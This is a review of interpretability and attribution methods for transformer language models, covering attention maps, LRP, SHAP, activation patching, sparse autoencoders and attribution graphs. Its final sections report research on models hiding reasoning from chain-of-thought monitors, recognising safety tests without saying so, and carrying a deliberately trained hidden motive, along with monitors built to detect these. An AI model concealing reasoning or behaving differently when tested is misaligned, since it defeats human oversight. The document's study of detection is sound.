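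Other measurements did differ between successes and failures. On the same strongly favoured words, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a failure requires the word to remain likely. In the last layer, the feed-forward network pushed harder towards the forbidden word in failures. Rana averaged attention over all heads and looked only at the position where the answer begins, so he could have missed a difference in a few heads.

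In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention instead of only observing it. They studied function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). In OPT-1.3B, a small text generator, replacing the prepositions before a word usually made that word harder to predict than replacing the same number of content words did. If attention measured this contribution, giving function tokens more attention might improve predictions.

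Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of all function tokens before the softmax, which raised their average attention weight by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model seemed to get worse, and gains and losses in OPT roughly cancelled out. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through how much attention they receive.

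The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The increase in attention was confirmed only over a distance of five tokens, while the reported predictions depended on text 40 to 90 tokens back. Each Llama result comes from two random samples. A uniform increase across all heads may also help in some heads and do harm in others.

### Explaining an output or describing a head

Several studies have found that attention heads track grammar, for instance by linking words that depend on each other or that refer to the same thing. Vashishth and colleagues began their work because these findings seemed to contradict Jain and Wallace. But the two kinds of study test different claims. A researcher can show that a head links verbs to their objects by comparing its weights with the grammar of many sentences, without looking at the model's predictions. Using that head to explain a prediction also requires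 evidence that the head's output affected the prediction.

An attention head could link "not" to "good" in every review and still have no influence on the prediction, because its output is tiny or later layers cancel it. Bastings and Filippova reject attention as a measure of which words mattered, but they consider studying what heads do a "perfectly justified research goal". They also accept that attention can have other uses, and mention an experiment in which highlights from attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the highlighted words caused the model's output.

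## Do attribution methods built for transformers do better?

An attention map leaves out how tokens mix across layers, what the value vectors contain, what later layers do with them, and whether a word counts for or against the output. Several methods built for transformers account for some of these factors while still giving each input token one score. Most need access to the model's internals, which LIME and SHAP don't require.

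### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout traces attention back to the input words by multiplying the layers' grids, and attention flow is a variant from the same paper. Both start from each layer's average grid $W$ and add the residual connection:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is a grid in which every token attends only to itself.

Suppose a two-layer model processes three tokens: a classification token, "not" and "good". In the first layer, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens each attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.9 of its attention to "good" and 0.1 to "not". An attention map of the last layer would show "good" as nine times as important as "not".

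With the residual connections included, "good" draws 0.4 from "not" and 0.6 from itself in the first layer. In the second, the classification token draws 0.45 from "good", 0.05 from "not" and 0.5 from itself. Rollout adds up the paths to each word:

$$\text{not: } 0.45 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.23, \qquad \text{good: } 0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.27$$

The two words now score almost the same, because most of what reached the classification token from "not" travelled through "good".

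Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between the classification token and each word. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. "Not" gets 0.4 through "good" and 0.05 directly, for a total of 0.45, the same as "good". The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so the calculation is slow on long texts.

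In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the output. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The same gradient comparison on the small model gave 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

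Rollout and flow account for mixing between layers, but they leave out value vectors, feed-forward networks and the signs of contributions. They also produce the same map whichever class the user wants explained. In text generators, they give early tokens higher scores because more positions can attend to them, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this first. GlobEnc, a later version of rollout, includes layer normalisation and the vector lengths used in norm-based analysis, but its scores still can't show that a word counts against the output.

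### Combining attention with gradients

A gradient can tie an explanation to a particular class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes a method that gives each attention head a relevance score, combines it with the gradient for the chosen class, and discards negative contributions. The method then combines the results across layers, much as rollout does.

In the three-word review from the discussion of attention's formulas, "popular" had the highest attention weight, but "questionable" caused the negative verdict. Multiplying each weight in that one-layer model by its gradient for the negative verdict gives −0.1 for "popular", +1.2 for "questionable" and 0 for "film". Discarding negative numbers correctly leaves only "questionable", but the map then no longer shows that "popular" counted against the verdict. A user would have to request a second map,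 for the positive class, to see that.

Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan designed for text generators, also includes the value vectors. For one layer, token $i$ gets

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is an entry of the token's value vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the matching entry of the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ measures attention. For $\lambda_i$, Huang and Chan rescale the attention scores to run from 0 to 1 instead of using softmax, which they consider too sharply peaked. This can depart a long way from what the model computed. Attention scores of 10, 8 and 0 would give softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0, but rescaling gives 1, 0.8 and 0.

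### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can miss a feature that matters, because it describes only tiny changes. Suppose a model's output is $x$ up to a maximum of 1, and the input is 2. The output is 1, but the gradient is zero because a small change in $x$ has no effect. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving to the real input $x$ in small steps, and averaging the gradients along the way:

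$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

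For text, most points on this path are embeddings that match no word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, mentions a variant that follows a curved path closer to real words. According to the notes, the standard method takes roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model, and changing the baseline can change the scores dramatically.

Bau Lab also recommends gradient-based methods over LIME and SHAP for transformers, arguing that transformers can't represent additive models. But integrated gradients, like LIME and SHAP, gives each token one score, and its scores must add up to a fixed total, so it also has to divide interactions between tokens. If a model multiplies two inputs and the baseline is zero, each input gets half of the product. So the theorem about additive models is no reason to prefer integrated gradients.

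Madsen and colleagues object to gradients for a different reason. They call scores faithful only if they predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of the changes people want to make. People usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed, but a gradient describes the effect of a much smaller change.

### Passing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the model's output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. In a linear layer, where neuron $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input neuron gets credit in proportion to its contribution:

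$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a value of 2, and that neuron has a relevance of 4, the inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for amounts that go to the model's constants. The software adds a small number to the denominator, which is the neuron's value, to avoid dividing by zero.

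Transformers also multiply attention weights by value vectors and normalise vectors by dividing them by a standard deviation. An LRP version from 2022, sometimes called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. In the three-word review, each word's score is then its exact contribution to the output, so the scores reflect the value vectors, the final layer and the sign. But the scores leave out each word's influence on the attention weights.

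AttnLRP, introduced in 2024, is designed to include that influence. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half the credit. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. "Film" could therefore get a nonzero score for drawing attention away from the other words. AttnLRP still treats the standard deviation as a constant. Both versions need only one forward and one backward pass.

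Dividing credit equally at each multiplication makes the scores depend on how the program groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the factor 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives every factor 8 either way. In two equivalent image classifiers whose attention had no softmax, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its multiplications, so nobody can regroup them to run the same test.

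Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods also leave out the encoding of word order. Suppose an entry of a word's embedding is 3, the matching entry of its positional embedding is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2. The word's share is 1.5 and the position's is 0.5, so a method that keeps only the word's share loses a quarter of the relevance. Their method also assigns relevance to position, including in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys. They report significantly better results than AttnLRP on both text and images. But their final score for each token adds up only the positive entries, so it can't show evidence against the output.

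### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit also divides the output score among parts of the model, treating attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward networks back to the input tokens.

The test used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each method explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms, and a good explanation was supposed to highlight the verb's subject. The table shows how often one of the two tokens the method scored highest belonged to the subject, counting only sentences where the model chose the right form.

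| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.885 | 0.614 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.688 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.292 | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but ALTI-Logit beat it on GPT-2, and the plain gradient matched it on BERT-base. On Llama, the plain gradient was barely better than chance. Arras and colleagues don't know why the ranking of methods differs between model families. In their examples from a smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the start-of-text marker as well as to the subject, so attention sinks may be part of the reason.

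The subject is a reasonable standard for this task, but other words can also reveal the grammatical number. In "these keys", a model could correctly rely on "these", and the benchmark would count that as a mistake. Mistakes in the labels can affect scores more than the choice of method does. An earlier benchmark always marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. On a measure of how high the subject ranks, ALTI-Logit on the small GPT-2 scored about 0.60 with that benchmark and 0.81 with the corrected one. LRP scored 0.71 on the same measure.

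Two of the five researchers had also worked on AttnLRP, although their results on GPT-2 favour a competitor. They left out integrated gradients and perturbation-based methods, partly because these need extra computation and settings, so the comparison doesn't show whether AttnLRP finds subjects better than LIME or SHAP.

### Deletion tests on transformers

You et al. compared methods on BERT classifiers in two ways. They calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the effects of hiding one token at a time. They also removed tokens in order of score, once lowest first and once highest first. The model's output should degrade less when the lowest-scored tokens go first, so a larger gap between the output curves for the two orders is better.

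| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Gap, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Gap, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one token | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Both LRP methods did much better than rollout and integrated gradients. On short reviews, AttnLRP had the larger gap, but LRP with constant attention agreed far better with the effects of single deletions.

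On long reviews, both also had about twice the gap of leaving out one token, although You and colleagues treat that method as the standard the others should approximate. This is probably because long reviews are redundant, so deleting one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing several. A method can therefore correlate poorly with single deletions because it has found words that matter only together.

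Results on newer language models also vary by task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* tested integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the model's performance when the highest-scored tokens were kept with its performance when they were masked. The gap was 62 points for questions about a passage, 15 for factual recall and 11 for film reviews. On the reviews, performance was still 81 with the top tokens masked, so the remaining words were usually enough to determine the verdict.

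Explanations of generated text can improve if they account for how earlier output tokens affect later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the attribution scores for successive output tokens into a graph, so that credit given to an earlier output token can pass back to the prompt. In perturbation tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this improved all five underlying attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average.

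### Where LIME and SHAP do well

LIME has beaten some methods designed for neural networks. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, compared LIME with integrated gradients and GlobEnc on BERT models that detect replies to hate speech. They removed the four highest-scored tokens from texts of 10 to 30 tokens and recorded how the class probability changed.

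A faithful method's scores should have a strong negative correlation with the change in probability when each token is removed. On replies from Twitter, the median correlation was −0.54 for LIME, −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for integrated gradients. Removing a high-scored token produced a pronounced drop in probability only with LIME, and often raised the probability with the other two. But the typical change was close to zero for all three methods, and the Twitter test had only 55 texts. The test also resembles LIME's own procedure, which gives LIME an advantage.

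People rated LIME highest on average for understandability, sufficiency, trustworthiness, satisfaction and helpfulness. Its lead over integrated gradients was statistically significant on every criterion except satisfaction. But each method kept its original visual design, so the ratings may partly reflect how the explanations looked.

When participants guessed the model's output, integrated gradients helped them slightly more than the other two methods, by 2.9 per cent, although they felt least confident with it. The task used the same five texts throughout, and the model had classified all of them correctly, so participants could also succeed by judging the texts themselves.

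Text length seems to matter for LIME. *ICE* tested four methods on BERT by keeping only the 20% of tokens that each method scored highest. The table shows how much of the original prediction remained, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no more than with an empty text.

| Texts | LIME | Integrated gradients | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | **0.617** | 0.492 | 0.398 | 0.394 |
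| Sentence pairs | **0.450** | 0.406 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| Long film reviews | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.385 | **0.519** |
| Passages with yes-or-no questions | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.066 | **0.071** |
| Passages with multiple-choice questions | 0.068 | 0.071 | **0.103** | 0.079 |

LIME came first on both kinds of short text and third or last on all three kinds of longer text. One likely reason is that LIME needs more perturbations to produce stable scores on longer texts. The classification of a short review also often depends on a few words, which leaves fewer interactions for an additive model to miss. Even on the short reviews, LIME's selection was significantly better than random selections for only 11 per cent of individual texts.

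SHAP can rank words well on longer texts too, as its strong results against SLALOM on film and restaurant reviews showed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 texts per task. In its deletion tests, LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant of SHAP all beat random scores and leaving out one word at a time. Replacing words with mask tokens instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on sentence pairs from 0.658 to 0.584, but the three methods kept their lead. These results support testing words in combination rather than one at a time, but they don't show that LIME or SHAP is better than methods built for transformers, because the comparison included no gradient, attention or LRP method.

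Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, defends the practical use of these methods in Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. He treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. Given the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", a model assigned "No" a probability of about 36 per cent, and SHAP can divide the logarithm of that probability among the question's eight tokens. A user can also group several tokens, for example by replacing a whole place name with another, so that the scores describe the effect of changing the place.

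Molnar estimates that Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred model calls. That is nearly enough to calculate them exactly for an eight-token question, which has only 256 subsets of tokens. A six-token answer to that question gives 48 pairs of input and output tokens to score. Molnar also notes that without access to probabilities, the explanation can register only changes to the most likely token. Molnar shows that people can calculate these scores for language models with a tolerable amount of computation, but not that the scores are faithful to the model.

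LIME and SHAP are therefore most useful when the input is short or has few parts, and the user can read the probability of a fixed output and wants to know what happens when those parts are missing. The model must also be able to handle inputs with missing parts. *ICE* found that attention scores on GPT-2 beat random selections 60 per cent of the time when words were deleted, but only 13 per cent of the time when unknown-word tokens replaced them. LIME and SHAP would give the model the same kinds of damaged input.

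### Rankings that change with the test

A small change to the test can reverse a result. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, *ICE* reports that attention's selections beat random ones 86 per cent of the time when the unselected words were deleted, but 43 per cent when they were replaced with words from other texts. On long film reviews, replacement instead raised the figure from 71 to 92 per cent. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether attention met the paper's threshold for positive evidence.

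Rewording the prompt had an even larger effect on GPT-2. On the sentence-pair task, attention's win rate was 71.5 percentage points higher than the gradient's with one wording and 2.7 points lower with another. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time on this three-way task, so these explanations are of a model that was mostly guessing. But the ranking of the methods also changed between prompts for short film reviews and news topics, where GPT-2's accuracy was mostly higher.

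Averages over datasets can hide such reversals. On one of the two models Huang and Chan tested, Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness came entirely from a set of yes-or-no questions on which all methods had unusually large scores. On the other four datasets, Value Zeroing averaged 0.568, plain attention 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. On the other model, randomly assigned scores had the highest comprehensiveness for short film reviews.

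No ranking of the methods holds across these models, tasks and measures. LRP methods perform well on several transformers and need little compute, so they are reasonable candidates when the model's weights are available. Developers still have to test them on their own model and task, comparing them with random scores and using at least two ways of removing words.

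## What can be learned by intervening inside the model?

An attribution score can show that part of a prompt changed the answer, but not what the model did with that part. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When researchers added a sentence implying that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. LIME or SHAP would probably give the added sentence a high score, but wouldn't show how it led to wrong answers.

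The researchers examined and changed the model's internal state and found that signals related to harm and refusal reduced the attention that certain heads gave to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

Experiments like this belong to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a model's inner workings. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from local explanation, but the two overlap when a researcher traces how a model produced one output. Intervening gives direct evidence that an internal state affects the output. Researchers still have to work out what the state represents, and their interpretation can be plausible without being faithful to the model.

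### Copying a state from one run into another

*Activation patching* runs a model on two texts, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose a classifier gives log odds of +3 to "The film was very good" and −2 to "The film was not good". Both texts have five tokens, so every vector in one run has a counterpart in the other. A researcher runs the model on the "very good" text again, but replaces selected vectors after layer 6 with those from the "not good" run. With invented numbers, the results might be:

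| Vectors copied from the "not good" run | Log odds | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 0% |
| Fourth token ("not") | +2.5 | 10% |
| Fifth token ("good") | −1 | 80% |
| All five tokens | −2 | 100% |

The share is the change in the output divided by the full difference of 5. Copying all five vectors must give −2, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the "not good" run. Copying only the vector for "good" moves the output most of the way to −2, so by layer 6 this vector carries most of the effect of the negation.

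Researchers can patch a single attention head or feed-forward network in the same way. Many use the results to find a *circuit*, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines as the smallest part of the model's computation that behaves like the whole model on a given task.

Patching has some of the same weaknesses as deleting words. The result depends on the comparison text, much as a SHAP score depends on the baseline. The copied vector comes from a real run, but the model may never have produced it alongside the vectors now around it. If two heads both carry the negation, patching only one may change little, even though the model uses both.

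### Splitting vectors into features

A head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split a model's vectors into simpler parts, called *features*. It turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $a$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. In a basic version:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + c$$

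Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k$$

Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space, and $a_k$ measures how active feature $k$ is. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports training a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal vectors.

This training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually label each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active. The label can be misleading about what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active on texts about the colour green and promoted green-related words. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature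 turned out to concern numerical colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the code the model gave for green to the code for blue.

The researchers then gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Opus had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, its score improved to 0.355. The sample is small, but the result shows that a convincing label may reveal little about a feature's effect.

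### Applying SHAP to features

If features are better units than words, SHAP might identify the important ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with single-sentence film reviews:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the vector of each review's last token, taken from layer 7, into 32,768 features.
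2. They trained two small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. Their accuracy was 76 and 74 per cent.
3. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output, and averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews.
4. They increased each of 116 frequently active features in GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

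The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these changes.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP predicted the size of the effects moderately well, but neither of its correlations with their direction was statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.279 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in rank. The linear probe's weights, which take no extra work to obtain, predicted direction much better.

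Averaging the scores explains at least part of SHAP's failure on direction. For linear models, including linear probes, a feature's SHAP score in one review is its weight times the difference between its activity there and its average activity in a set of background reviews. Over many reviews, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so every feature's average score should be close to zero. The sign of that average then depends largely on how the 100 background reviews happened to differ from the 2,000 scored ones, so a feature with a strongly positive weight could easily get a negative average.

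Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effects of switching off features that were active in the same review. The average correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, so the scores contained only a little information about direction.

SHAP also explained the probes, while the interventions changed GPT-2 itself. A probe can learn that a feature tends to occur in positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use that feature to choose the next word, so SHAP could be faithful to the probe and still predict GPT-2's behaviour badly. For the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so here too agreement between methods did not indicate accuracy.

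They also edited sentences to change their sentiment in known ways. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored a changed feature higher than a random one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, SHAP did so 52 per cent of the time, close to guessing, although GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. They suggest that a deletion may change many features, each too slightly to detect. The study used one small model, one layer and one task.

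### Attribution graphs

A list of important features doesn't show how they work together. *Attribution graphs* connect the features that were active on one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. They train a *replacement model* in which sparse features stand in for the feed-forward networks. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward network and all later ones.
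2. For the chosen prompt, they fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values that the original model computed. They also add *error nodes*, which make up the difference between the replacement's outputs and the original's.
3. They calculate the contribution of each feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ as $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. These contributions are the arrows of the graph.
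4. They remove nodes and arrows with little influence on the output, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The contributions to a feature add up, as in LIME's surrogate. But each feature becomes active only above a threshold, so a graph can represent an interaction. For example, "Texas" and "capital" together may activate a feature that neither would activate alone.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised that answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Scores for the input words would probably highlight "Dallas" and "capital" in either case. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" features to "Austin", as well as a more direct one.

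To test this, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. These results are good evidence that an intermediate step contributed to the answer, though the shortcut may have contributed too.

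Interventions don't always confirm the details of a proposed mechanism. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimated the size of the result and another that calculated its last digit. Suppressing features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

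In many of these tests, the researchers set a feature to a negative value instead of zero. Features are never negative in an ordinary run, so this puts the model in a state unlike any it normally produces, much as removing words from the input does. An effect shows that the model can respond to the feature's direction, but the size of the effect may not match the feature's ordinary influence.

### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

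On the prompt it was built for, the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This isn't evidence of faithfulness, because error nodes guarantee the match by adding back whatever the replacement fails to reconstruct. Without that correction, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because the test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody can interpret the error nodes that represent it.

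Comparing the graphs with interventions in the original model gives better evidence. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the replacement model, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged further in later layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for a short chain of steps than for a long one.

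The graphs also trace what information moves from one token to another without explaining the attention weights that moved it. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention weights. Their interventions kept those weights fixed too, so they couldn't reveal this kind of error. Researchers can study the causes of attention separately, as in the experiment with harmful requests, where the explanation involved features that changed the attention.

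Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. A reader who builds a graph for a new prompt should expect to learn less than those examples suggest.

Some researchers now question whether a replacement model is necessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a model's own neurons are rarely active in ways that matter, and that people can describe them briefly and predict when they fire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that early researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Studying neurons directly would avoid reconstruction errors. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features did better than neurons on all their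 measures of interpretability and graph quality. Descriptions of neurons would also need the same test as the two "green" features, because knowing when a neuron fires doesn't establish its effect on an answer.

### The model's own explanations

People can also ask a language model for its reasons, or read the reasoning it writes before answering, known as its *chain of thought*. These are easy to read and can describe several steps, unlike a score for each word. But the model generates them as text, with no guarantee that they describe the computation behind the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether a model's output is faithful to its stated reasoning. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the evidence models cited often failed to reproduce their answers.

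A chain of thought is more informative when the model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, but this is becoming less common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These models can more easily leave out steps that affected the answer, even if the reasoning they do write down is accurate.

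### Translating internal activity into text

A *natural language autoencoder* produces an explanation from a model's internal vectors instead of asking the model for its reasons. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system with three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study and stays unchanged. The second receives a vector from the first and writes a description of it. The third tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for an accurate reconstruction.

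A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the vector, but some of its statements may still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Some descriptions contain made-up details, including one that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. A reader can catch such errors by checking the original text, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and try to confirm those themes by other methods.

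Researchers used the system to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 per cent of the descriptions suggested that it recognised the test. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent for real conversations. The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that the system mentions tests everywhere. But if a vector contains information about an artificial-looking scenario, the copy of the model that writes the descriptions might infer that the scenario is a test even if the original model did not. And even if the original model did recognise the test, that wouldn't show that the recognition changed its behaviour.

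An experiment with a known answer provides stronger evidence. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated investigators then tried to identify the motive without seeing the training data. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoders' descriptions clearly contained useful information, but most attempts still failed.

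The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every vector it describes. The *Jacobian lens* takes less, and uses averaged gradients to translate a vector into individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version groups similar vectors and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it identified intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

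Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes this change at Google DeepMind. A year later, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has been more practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it in production. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
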